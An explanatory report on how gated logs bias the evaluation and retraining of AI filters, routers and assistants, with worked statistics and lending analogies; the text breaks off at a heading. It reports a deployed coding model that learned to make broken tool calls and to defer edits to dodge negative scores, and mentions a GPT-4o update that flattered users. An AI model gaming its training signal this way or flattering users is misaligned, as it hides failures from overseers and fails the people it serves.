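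When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI also had sets of deliberately difficult prompts, but only for disallowed content such as sexual material. In those categories, replay got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Replay was less accurate at predicting the size of a rate. For a form of misbehaviour called "calculator hacking", it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay set-up and the live service, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what people asked. In 11 of 20 categories, replay beat the assumption that the rate would stay the same, but its average error score across all categories was no lower.

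A provider could replay blocked prompts in the same way to see whether the model would have given a useful answer, a harmful one or another refusal. But Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply at a time, so their method can't show whether a user would have been satisfied, asked for more or left. They also excluded business customers, Codex and conversations with attached files, where the hidden demand may differ.

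Replay and simulation are most useful for deciding what to test on real users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes before releasing a new AI agent to customers. Nubank found faulty tool calls and a badly configured server this way, but it still uses live results to decide what to deploy.

### Reviewing a random sample of blocks

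Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests in a month. Reviewers read 200 of them, chosen at random, and judge that 150 were legitimate. The estimated legitimate share is 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore 69% to 81%, or 6,900 to 8,100 legitimate requests among those blocked. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many reviews.

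The range accounts only for sampling error. If reviewers mislabel 10% of legitimate requests and 10% of illegitimate ones, correcting for those errors gives (0.75 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 81%, or about 8,100 legitimate requests, which is already at the edge of the range.

The sample has to be random because reviewing only the most suspicious cases gives a distorted picture. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers can learn the wrong signs of fraud because they usually focus on suspicious claims. It recommends picking claims at random, giving those that look more suspicious a higher chance of selection.

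Blocks can have unequal chances of being reviewed, as long as the analyst corrects for this. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 blocks have very high risk scores, and reviewers read 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000. They find 21 legitimate requests in the high-risk sample and 81 in the other. Pooling the two samples suggests that 51% of blocked requests were legitimate. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 1,000 × 0.21 + 9,000 × 0.81 = 7,500 legitimate requests, or 75%.

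Reviewers should also judge without knowing what the filter decided. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) gives a good example. Fifty outside participants judged 790 short pieces of AI-generated video, including some that an automatic checker had flagged and some it had passed. At least three people judged each piece, without seeing the prompt or the automatic verdicts, and the researchers weighted the results to match the full set. The participants agreed closely on what to withhold. A provider reviewing blocked text would have to show reviewers the prompt, and it should expect less agreement when people might ask the same question for harmless or harmful reasons.

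### Combining logs, a small experiment and replay

The tests can be combined so that each covers gaps in the others. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) designed a way to combine a large log, a small randomised experiment and offline replay to compare language models when users choose which model to use. Because of that choice, each model's ratings come from the kind of people who like it.

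The experiment assigns models to users at random and records how satisfied the users are with the answers. This gives a scoring rule, r(x, m), which is the average satisfaction with answer m to request x. Replay then shows which answers each model tends to give, and the value of model a for request x is the average of r(x, m) over the answers m that it gives.

In a made-up example, 80% of users in the experiment are satisfied with a detailed answer and 40% with a short one. In replay, model A gives a detailed answer 70% of the time and model B 30% of the time. Model A would therefore satisfy 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of users, and model B 52%. In the log, however, 73% of A's users and 75% of B's are satisfied, because people who like short answers tend to choose B. An analyst with only the log would pick model B, which is worse for the average user.

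Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and replay are enough to identify each model's value, under these conditions:

- The experiment really does assign models at random.
- Replay gives the same answers as the live model would, and the experiment includes answers like them.
- Satisfaction means the same thing in the log, in the experiment and in future use.
- The model's answer depends only on the recorded request, not on anything else about the user.
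- The requests in the experiment are typical of those the provider cares about.

The log isn't necessary for the proof, but it can make the estimates less noisy. In a test on news summaries, the researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much quality was lost by recommending the wrong model. With 2,000 logged ratings and only 20 from the experiment, the best method that used the log lost 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 to 0.0128. These results come from 48 articles and simulated users, and no method was best in every test.

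An AI provider could use this design to measure what users lose when a filter sends them to a weaker fallback model. The provider would randomly assign borderline but acceptable requests to the strong or the weak model, and replay the rest. The design doesn't extend to requests that the experiment never answers, because there are no user reactions to learn from. It also assumes a single question and answer, so it can't account for a user who repeatedly rewords a refused prompt. People who never send a request are absent from all three sources.

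### Requests that no test should answer

Exploration sometimes means answering a random share of the requests a filter would normally block, and the records can later help train a better filter. A wrong decision about a mildly rude joke does little harm. But if a quarter of the blocked requests are attempts at misuse, answering 100 blocked requests at random means helping with about 25 such attempts.

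Some requests should never be part of such a test, however small the sample:

- practical help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- sexual material involving children
- working attacks on hospitals, power grids or other essential systems
- help with hurting a particular person
- methods of suicide or self-harm for someone who seems to be at risk

A single answer to any of these could contribute to irreversible harm, and a more accurate estimate doesn't justify that risk. A small sampling rate also gives little protection against repeated requests. If the service answers 1% of such requests at random, someone who sends the same request 300 times has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. Even in a low-risk test, the provider should therefore make the random choice once per person and topic, so that repeating a request doesn't raise the chance of an answer.

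For requests outside these categories, reviewers should first read a sample of previously blocked requests of each kind. The provider can then answer a random share of new requests, but only of the kinds where mistakes would be minor. It should decide in advance how many bad outcomes would end the test.

The provider can still learn a good deal about the forbidden requests without answering them. Trained reviewers can count them, sort them by subject and estimate how many came from the same people. The provider can randomly vary the refusal's wording, or the safe information given with it, and see which version leads to fewer repeated attempts. It can also study legitimate need among vetted professionals, although their requests may not resemble those of the general public. Offline replay is a poor option here because it creates the dangerous text even if no user receives it, and some of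 this material is illegal to create.

The provider can still put a range on the number of legitimate requests when it cannot classify all of them. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 blocked requests fall into the forbidden categories, and tests on the other 9,500 show that 7,125 were legitimate. Even if the provider knows nothing about the motives behind the 500, the legitimate total must be between 7,125 and 7,625. This range is precise enough for planning capacity but much less useful for judging danger, because the 500 unresolved requests are the ones that could do the most harm.

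## What goes wrong when the next model is trained on gated logs

Live tests take time and carry some risk, so a provider may fit its next system to the log it already has. This creates a loop in which an error can grow with every round. The current gate determines which cases the log contains, the provider fits a new system to those cases as if they were all of demand, and the resulting gate determines what enters the next log.

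Providers can fit at least four things to their logs: the usage limit, the filter, the router that picks a model for each request, and the assistant itself.

| Fitted to the log | What is missing | What the fit infers | What the new gate then hides | Evidence for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | Requests above the old limit | Users wanted only what they sent | Requests between the new limit and the old one | Theory and simulations from airlines and shops |
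| Filter | What refused requests would have led to | Such requests are dangerous | More requests of the same kind | A proof and a lending simulation |
| Router | The answer from the model it didn't pick | The faster model was good enough | Demand for the stronger model | Inferred; OpenAI has described only the training |
| Assistant | Reactions of users who left, and attempts the training ignored | Those replies did no harm | Tasks the assistant now avoids | Seen in a deployed coding model |

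### A limit that shrinks while demand stays the same

Suppose a provider resets its monthly limit to 1.2 times average recorded use, to leave the typical user some room. Each user's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 requests, and this distribution never changes. Average demand is 50, so a provider that recorded all demand would set the limit at 60.

Under a limit of L, a share L/100 of users want less than L, and they average L/2 requests. The rest stop at L. Average recorded use is therefore:

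(L/100) × (L/2) + (1 − L/100) × L = L − L²/200

At a limit of 60 this gives 60 − 18 = 42, so the next limit is 1.2 × 42 = 50.4.

| Resets so far | Limit | Average recorded use | Users stopped by the limit | Average unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 42.0 | 40% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 50% | 12.3 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 35.0 | 55% | 15.0 |
| 12 | 34.2 | 28.4 | 66% | 21.6 |
| Many | 33.3 | 27.8 | 67% | 22.2 |

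The limit stops changing when the rule returns the same limit it was given, so L = 1.2 × (L − L²/200). Dividing by L gives 1 = 1.2 × (1 − L/200), and L = 200 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 33.3. By then, unmet demand has nearly tripled, although what users want has not changed.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier. With 1.5 instead of 1.2, the limit settles at 66.7, fairly close to the 75 that full data would give. With 1.1 it settles at 18.2, where full data would give 55, and with 1 or less it shrinks towards zero. The starting limit doesn't affect where it settles. With a multiplier of 1.2, a provider that began with a limit of 20 would see it rise to 33.3 and might think the rule was working.

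Average use also doesn't reveal the problem, because the final limit is exactly 1.2 times recorded use, as the provider intended. The provider would have to check the share of users who reach the limit. The product-limit estimator doesn't help if the provider uses only the latest month's records, since everyone then has the same limit and the estimator's lowest value is the recorded average. Keeping the records from the month with a limit of 60 would stop the fall at 50.4.

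*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows a similar decline in simulated shop stock. After each stock-out, a standard forecasting method that treated sales as demand set a lower stock level, which led to more lost sales and even lower forecasts. According to the paper, the simulation is unrealistic because any inventory manager would step in. Staff who review an AI company's limits would probably step in too, but a system that automatically resets limits for thousands of small accounts might run for months before anyone checked it.

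### The spiral-down effect in airline pricing

Airlines can fall into a similar loop even when they turn nobody away. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, trace it to wrong assumptions about how customers behave.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, and the airline holds some back for full-fare passengers and sells the rest cheaply. Fifty passengers buy only full-fare tickets. Another 50 book earlier and buy a cheap ticket if there is one, or pay full fare if there isn't. For each flight, the airline holds back 5% fewer seats than the number of full-fare tickets it sold on the previous flight.

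If the airline starts by holding back all 100 seats, everyone pays full fare. It then holds back 95, five flexible passengers buy cheap tickets, and full-fare sales fall to 95. Next time it holds back about 90. The decline continues until every flexible passenger flies cheaply and the airline holds back only 47 or 48 seats. If a cheap ticket costs 70% of the full fare, revenue falls from 100 full fares to the equivalent of 85.

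The airline served every passenger, so it had no censored records to correct. Its mistake was treating full-fare demand as fixed, when it depended on how many cheap seats were on sale.

An earlier summary with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), describes a simulated 100-seat flight for which the best number of seats to hold back was 95. Using its mistaken model without any updating, the airline would have held back 70. When it instead kept adjusting the number according to its full-fare sales, it did worse than if it had left the model alone, because the number sank to the worst possible value in ten simulated runs.

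Many customers of AI services are flexible too. They will accept an answer from a fast model by default, but would choose a stronger one if they had to pick. A provider might reserve capacity for the strong model based on last month's use. If it then makes the fast model the default more often because capacity is short, next month's log will record less use of the strong model, which will seem to justify a smaller reserve.

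### A router that sees only one answer

At the launch in August 2025, OpenAI said it continuously trained the GPT-5 router on this kind of data, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

Suppose the router sends 90 hard questions to the fast model, and the reasoning model would have given a clearly better answer to 40 of them. Only five of the users who asked those 40 questions switch models. The rest don't realise a better answer was available, or have used up their reasoning allowance. If only switches count as mistakes, the training data would show five mistakes in 90, about 6%, when the true figure is 44%. The retrained router would then send more hard questions to the fast model, and people who had never seen a reasoning answer would have even less reason to switch.

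The other two signals could prevent this. If users compare both models' answers to the same question, their preferences reveal what the router's choice would have hidden. Measured correctness helps where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, but less with advice or writing. OpenAI did not say how much weight each signal had, and its announcement contains no evidence that the router drifted towards the fast model. The large rise in reasoning use just after the launch suggests that it did not, at least for the first few days.

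OpenAI's later decision to withdraw automatic routing from its free and Go plans could still distort the data for a future router. OpenAI said feedback showed that these users preferred the standard chat experience, The Decoder reported. It also said it might bring routing back once the technology improved. If OpenAI trains the new router on logs from the period without routing, those logs will contain few reasoning requests from free users, partly because they had to select the reasoning model by hand.

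### A filter trained on what it let through

A filter's log can mislead in two ways, depending on what the provider uses as the label. The filter in the earlier example blocks 10,000 requests in a month, of which 7,500 are legitimate. If the provider uses the old filter's decisions as labels, it trains the new filter to treat all 7,500 as dangerous and any misuse the old filter missed as harmless.

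The provider might instead train only on served requests, whose outcomes it can see. But Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that this can produce a model as far as possible from the right one. Their example is about acceptance decisions in general, and it applies easily to a filter.

Suppose a filter receives only harmless requests, of which 10% are plain and 90% are technical. The filter has one setting, θ, which ranges from 0 to 5. It estimates the probability that a request is harmless as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for plain requests and 1/(1 + e^θ) for technical ones, and it serves the request if that probability is at least 50%.

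With full data, training looks for the θ that minimises the average prediction error:

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

This rises with θ, so the best setting is 0. Both kinds of request get a probability of 50%, and the filter serves everyone.

If θ starts slightly above 0, the filter gives technical requests just under a 50% chance of being harmless and refuses them all. The outcome log then contains only plain requests. The error on these requests is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum of 5. The filter now gives plain requests a 99.3% chance of being harmless and technical ones 0.7%. Training on full data would have pushed θ to the opposite end of its range.

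Users did not change their behaviour in this example, so the damage came entirely from the missing outcomes. The example is deliberately extreme because a single setting links the two kinds of request, so raising confidence in one lowers it in the other. A filter that could score them separately would have no data on technical requests and might leave their score unchanged, which is less harmful but still wrong. The proof shows how bad the error can get, but not how large it usually is.

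Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times, each time on 100,000 applicants whose credit scores responded to its decisions. When the lender retrained only on accepted applicants, its model moved further from the full-data model than it did under a robust method that allowed for the missing outcomes. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on accepted applicants alone.

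A provider can avoid much of this problem in a real filter by training it on prompts that people have read and labelled, because refused prompts usually stay in the log. The risk is greatest when the label depends on what happened after an answer, or when reviewers tend to agree with the filter's decision.

A filter can also appear to improve when harmless users give up. If two thirds of the 7,500 blocked legitimate requests disappear while the 2,500 blocked misuse attempts continue, the share of blocks that are correct rises from 25% to 50%. The filter hasn't changed, but a team that reviews the blocks each month would see what looks like better accuracy and have less reason to loosen it.

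### An assistant trained on conversations that continued

Several recent methods for improving an assistant from its logs learn from the message a user sends after a reply. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, built UNO, which turns users' comments into rules for a better answer. It first discards every conversation in which the user sent nothing after the first reply. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, built SLIFT, which learns from records of a request, a reply and the user's next message. It separates corrections that should apply every time from preferences that fit only some tasks, and ignores comments that give no clear direction.

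Both systems did well on benchmarks, so conversations that continue clearly contain useful training signal. But neither system learns anything from a user who reads a refusal and closes the window. Suppose a log has 1,000 refusals and 1,000 answers, and 30% of refused users send another message, compared with 57% of users who got answers. A training set that requires a next message would contain 300 refusals and 570 answers, so refusals would fall from half of the log to about a third of the training data. If the users with the most urgent needs leave fastest for another service, the remaining refusals will also make the problem look less serious than it is.

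Some complaints that reach the log may still have little effect. Wang, Su and colleagues describe a "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma", in which feedback that differs greatly from the model's expectations may contain valuable knowledge or just noise, and the system cannot reliably distinguish the two. UNO uses such feedback to train a separate critic instead of changing the answering model directly. A toxicologist's explanation of why a refusal was mistaken could easily be feedback of this kind.

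Complaints can also push training in the wrong direction, because people complain about correct refusals too. *WildReward* (2026) used the reactions in public chat logs to train a model that scores answers. It used another model to check the rejections and corrections for cases where the user was unhappy with a valid refusal, and fixed about 572 labels that would have led training to treat correct refusals as bad answers. These were only 0.3% of roughly 186,000 examples, but they all concerned refusals.

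A provider that trains its assistant on users' reactions to refusals can make it too strict or too permissive. It can become too strict when users who were wrongly refused leave without complaining, because the provider doesn't see the harm. Angry replies to correct refusals can make it too permissive, because they exaggerate the harm those refusals do. Which effect is larger depends on who leaves and who complains, and the provider can't work that out from the number of complaints alone.

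### Whose ratings reach the log

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have the same problem, because most people never press them. Let Q be the share of answers that satisfy users, and suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely to give a rating. The share of ratings that are positive is then:

Q / (Q + k(1 − Q))

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language model whose ratings were only 34% positive, although a corrected estimate put its true quality at 83%. If satisfied users who rate always press thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones thumbs-down, these figures imply that dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to rate. But the 83% is itself an estimate, and Morandi and Viswanathan tested their own correction only on simulated ratings.

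Ratings are less negative in other datasets. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of Claude's ratings in October 2024 and 73% in November were positive. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of an experimental chatbot in 2022 gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%.

A high share of positive ratings doesn't prove that satisfied users rate more often. If 95% of Claude's answers satisfied users, a positive share of 76% would mean that dissatisfied users were about six times as likely to rate. If only 60% did, satisfied users would be about twice as likely to rate. The ratings fit both cases, so an analyst needs a separate measure of satisfaction to find k.

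In the 2022 chatbot data, 29% of users' messages came from conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial, so some ratings probably came from people trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

People who leave the service distort the ratings further. Suppose 800 users like 80% of the answers, and 200 biologists, who often meet refusals, like only 20%. If everyone uses and rates the service equally often, 68% of ratings are positive. After the biologists cancel, the figure rises 12 points to 80%. This looks like progress, but a team that trained on the later ratings would learn nothing from biologists.

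OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings probably contributed to a worse model. It trained the April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, and soon rolled the update back because the model flattered users excessively. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The case is evidence that training on ratings can go wrong in a deployed assistant, but OpenAI did not say whether missing raters were part of the cause.

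### Deployed models that learned to avoid a score

The clearest published examples of an assistant loop come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two cases where gaps in the training data changed the model's behavior.

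Cursor's model Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an incorrect tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative score. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. A task with a 20% chance of success has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a broken call, which scores 0, is better. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

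In the second case, part of the score depended on the edits that Composer made to users' code. In training, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. The share of replies containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the scoring.

Neither case involved a safety refusal, but the same incentive could apply to one. If a provider leaves refusals out of training or scores them as zero, an assistant can learn to decline difficult tasks. The next log will then contain fewer attempts at those tasks, and analysts might conclude that users had stopped needing help with them.

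Cursor's code-suggestion system, Tab, withholds some suggestions on purpose. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the method with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion has an expected score of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%.

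The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore seems to have hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the suggestions that disappeared were probably unwanted. Problems arise when the model underestimates how likely users are to accept a suggestion. If users would accept 40% of a certain kind of suggestion but the trained model estimates 20%, Tab shows nothing, scores zero and collects no data that would reveal the error. Training includes some random behaviour, which can correct such errors as long as the model still occasionally shows that kind of suggestion.

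In a randomised comparison, a version of Composer 1.5 updated by learning from users made edits that stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The fall in complaints alone could have meant that unhappy users were leaving, but the rise in lasting edits makes a real improvement more likely.

### When learning from users decays

Few experiments have followed such learning for more than a few rounds. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, did so with small language models in 127 simulated runs, some lasting a simulated year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained only on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as good.

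Most runs used a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The score, from 0 to 100, was the average match on 50 test tasks.

| Who chose the lessons | Result in the shop |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | Rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there |
| The model, with the user's comments | Reached 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5 |
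| A separate reader of users' reactions | Two of five runs reached 55 and 57; three collapsed to between 0 and 3 on the first day |
| A stricter reader that waited for a clear verdict | Four of five runs stood at 53 to 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60 |

The early collapses happened because the reader mistook shoppers' politeness for success. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it for trying and left. The reader scored this as a complete success, and the model trained on the failed attempt. A run might have only a few lessons on the first night, so one or two such mistakes were enough to ruin it.

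The stricter reader kept nearly all failures out of the training set but also rejected most of the successes. Its four surviving runs had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when lessons were chosen by their true outcome. These runs still declined slowly, so a clean training set isn't always enough, although Kongsilp could not establish that the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

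In a second set of runs, the models handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The simulated customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order correctly, and often thanked it when it hadn't. The reader understood their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. The larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

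The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 13% even when its lessons were chosen by the true outcome. Of those lessons, 72% came from airline tasks, where it already succeeded most often. It improved slightly on those tasks and got worse at the others. The training data contained only correct answers, but mostly for the kind of work that had already gone well, which resembles what a gate does to a log.

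The experiments used simulated users, models that were tiny by current standards, and only a few runs per condition. In the shop, nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase. Larger models may judge their own work better, so the results are a reason for caution about long, unsupervised learning but don't predict what would happen with ChatGPT or Claude.

### Test sets with the same gaps

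A test set drawn from the log has the same gaps as the training data, so the pre-release testing that would normally catch a bad update can miss it. Suppose a new filter makes the same decisions as the old one, including the 7,500 wrongful blocks a month. If the provider tests it on harmless requests that the old filter allowed, the new filter allows all of them too, and its measured false-alarm rate is zero.

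A new filter that corrected some of those mistakes could score no higher than the old one on this test, because the test set would include none of the requests that only the new filter allows.

Tests of the assistant can pick the wrong model for the same reason. Suppose 90% of legitimate demand is everyday work and 10% is professional biology, which the filter blocks.

| | Everyday work | Biology | Score on the log | Score on all legitimate demand |
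|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91% | 30% | 91% | 84.9% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 90% | 89.0% |

The provider would release model A. If the provider later loosened the filter, biologists would get poor answers and many would leave again. The new log would then make it look as if there had never been much demand for biology.

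## Correcting the training data and testing the correction

A provider can correct for some of these gaps before it trains its next filter or assistant. The methods differ mainly in what they require. Inverse weighting requires a known probability that the service answered a request it would normally refuse, while other methods require an assumption about requests that nobody answered. Most of the evidence comes from lending, payment fraud and hospital tests. The one study here that used replies from language models simulated the users' ratings.

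### Weighting by a known release rate

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 are ordinary and 200 are mildly risky. It answers all the ordinary requests, and 640 of those answers satisfy the user. The filter would normally refuse the risky requests, but the service answers 20 of them chosen at random, and 10 of those answers satisfy the user.

The raw satisfaction rate is 650 / 820 = 79.3%. This is too high as an estimate for all 1,000 requests, because risky requests are 20% of what users sent but only 2% of what the service answered. Inverse weighting divides each record by its chance of being answered. That chance was 10% for the risky requests, so each of the 20 counts ten times:

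(640 + 10 × 10) / 1,000 = 74%

Training can use the same weights. A mistake on one of the 20 released requests then adds ten times as much to the loss, the total error that training is meant to reduce.

The weighted figure is noisier than the raw one because 20 answers stand in for 200. Its 95% range is about 70% to 78%. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (800 × 1² + 20 × 10²) ≈ 357, so the 820 weighted records give about as much precision as 357 equally weighted ones.

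If the service had answered none of the 200, there would be no answers from that group to weight. Satisfaction could then be anywhere from 64%, if all 200 answers would have failed, to 84%, if all would have succeeded.

Random release has a downside, though it can be small. *JUBILEE* (2026), which presents a simulated test environment for debt collection, compared a policy that never explored with one that made 8% of its decisions at random. Exploration lowered the policy's score by about 0.5%, but the comparison didn't measure the effect on cash collected. Operators of a safety filter can't rely on that figure, because the filter's mistakes can hurt people. They should randomly release only the minor kinds of request that are safe to test.

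### Doubly robust training

When the provider didn't set the release rate itself, it has to estimate the propensity, here the probability that a request with given features was answered. A doubly robust estimate adds a prediction of the outcome as insurance. Earlier, this method measured the effect of refusals on conversations. For satisfaction across all requests, the formula is:

estimate = average over all requests of [ m + (D / e) × (Y − m) ]

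Here m is the predicted chance that an answer would satisfy, e is the propensity, D is 1 if the service answered and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the answer satisfied. The first part uses a prediction for every request, and the second compares those predictions with the answers that exist.

Suppose half of the 200 risky requests in the example really would end in satisfaction. The table shows what happens if the analyst wrongly predicts 80% for them, wrongly puts the release rate at 5%, or makes both errors.

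| Analyst's mistake | Weighting alone | Prediction alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Wrong prediction | 74% | 80% | 74% |
| Wrong release rate | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| Both | 84% | 80% | 68% |

To train a model this way, the provider replaces satisfaction in the formula with the model's loss on each request and looks for the model with the lowest corrected average loss.

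*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the method to a model that will serve a different population from the one in the log. It multiplies each case's usual weight by the frequency of that kind of case in the new population divided by its frequency in the old. If biology is 5% of a service's requests now and the provider expects 10% after loosening a filter, each biology request has its usual weight doubled. On intensive-care records, the paper's estimator tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes or only for the change in population.

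The method still fails if something missing from the log affected both the decision to answer and the outcome, and Ulichney and Coston note that this can't be tested directly from the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lending, where staff may reject an applicant because of a court judgment that isn't in the scoring model's data. An AI company has the same problem if its staff block accounts after a tip from outside and don't record the reason.

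### Why a fixed threshold defeats weighting

If a filter refuses every request with a risk score above 0.7, the propensity above that score is zero and the weight, 1/0, is undefined. Software that fits a smooth curve may report a propensity of 0.001 instead, but there are still no answered requests to which the resulting weight of 1,000 could apply. In the doubly robust formula, D is 0 for all of these requests, so the correction term is zero and the estimate is just the prediction, which is based entirely on requests below the threshold.

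Propensities near zero also cause problems. At a propensity of 1%, one answer stands for 100 requests, so chance can strongly affect the estimate. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn that sharp decision rules produce such extreme propensities and make the estimates unstable. In the lending simulation of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, where the lender used a fixed threshold, the error of a doubly robust method's model grew far beyond that of every other method.

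Pooling logs from older versions of the gate can restore some overlap. If the threshold was 0.8 in May and 0.7 in June, May's log contains answers to requests scoring between 0.7 and 0.8. Kozodoi and colleagues accept pooling if the lender has documented every change and knows exactly how it approved loans. For a filter, May's users must also resemble June's. Neither month's log contains answers to requests scoring above 0.8.

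### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to guess how rejected applicants would have repaid, which they call *reject inference*. In the simplest version, they train a model on accepted applicants, use it to label the rejected ones as good or bad, and train a second model on both groups. These labels contain no new facts about repayment, so any mistake in the first model can pass into the second.

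Another version, called parcelling, assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. If 10% of accepted applicants in a score band defaulted, the lender might label 20% of the rejected ones in that band as defaults. The accuracy of the result then depends on whether doubling the rate was right. Lenders can sometimes buy records of how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but an AI provider normally can't see how a rival's model responded to a prompt that the provider refused.

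Kozodoi and colleagues could test their method unusually well because the lender they studied had approved some loans at random. The method labels only a selected subset of rejected applicants, using one model to assign the labels and another to screen new applicants. It beat the alternatives they tried, but they concluded that reject inference had only "modest potential". They also found that testing such methods on previously accepted clients gives misleading results, which casts doubt on the many earlier studies that relied on such tests.

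### The German bank data

A more ambitious approach is to estimate how the decision depended on the missing outcome itself. This requires a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that predicts the outcome but had no influence on the decision once the outcome and the other recorded facts are taken into account. If this fact differs between accepted and rejected applicants, the difference provides some information about the missing outcomes.

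A German bank's records show how hard it is to find a usable shadow variable. The bank received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. An analysis published in 2013 used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable, because it seemed to have no influence on acceptance. Bücker, who co-wrote that analysis, reproduced it almost exactly in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) and then checked whether time at an address predicted default. It hardly did, scoring 0.33 on a standard test of predictive strength on which a usable variable should reach about 10.

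None of the other 12 characteristics would have worked either. The four that passed the test of not influencing acceptance scored at most 3.0 for predicting default. Only the credit bureau score scored above 10, and the bank had relied on it heavily when choosing whom to accept. With the weights implied by the original estimate, the effective sample size was 154.

The resulting uncertainty is enormous. For two applicants who look identical on paper, one who will repay and one who won't, Bücker's nominal 95% range for the original model implies that the bank's odds of accepting the one who will repay were between 1.6 and about 600,000 times its odds of accepting the other. Even that range isn't guaranteed to be wide enough. Bücker concludes that the data don't identify what the correction is supposed to correct.

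More records didn't yield a shadow variable. Lending Club, an American lender, published data on about 1.84 million applications from 2014, including those it declined. Bücker tested six characteristics and found that all of them had influenced the decision. A competent lender uses whatever predicts repayment, which leaves no characteristic to serve as a shadow variable.

A safety filter that reads the whole prompt creates the same problem. The provider would need a fact that is not in the prompt and that the filter does not use, such as whether the user's employer belongs to a professional register. That fact would also have to predict harm strongly, and people could fake it if it became useful to them.

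### When accuracy rises and recall collapses

Reject inference can also make a system look better while it gets worse. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested several such methods with repeated retraining on three real lending datasets. Accuracy rose, but recall, the share of defaulters the model identified, fell sharply.

A hypothetical filter shows how accuracy can rise while recall falls. In its first test, 100 of 1,000 served requests are harmful. The filter catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 91% and its recall is 60%. After several rounds of retraining, only 30 of the 1,000 requests in the test set are harmful, because the gate has already removed most of the harmful ones. The new filter catches three and wrongly flags five, so its accuracy is 96.8% and its recall is 10%.

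Scarone and Baeza-Yates then had the simulated lender approve a share of rejected applicants at random. Accuracy was highest without these random approvals, but they improved the model's ability to screen out defaulters. Approving 2% to 5% was enough to diagnose how serious the loop was, with almost no loss. Retraining a good filter is harder than diagnosing the loop, so the same share may not be enough for a provider to do it.

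### When guessing helped

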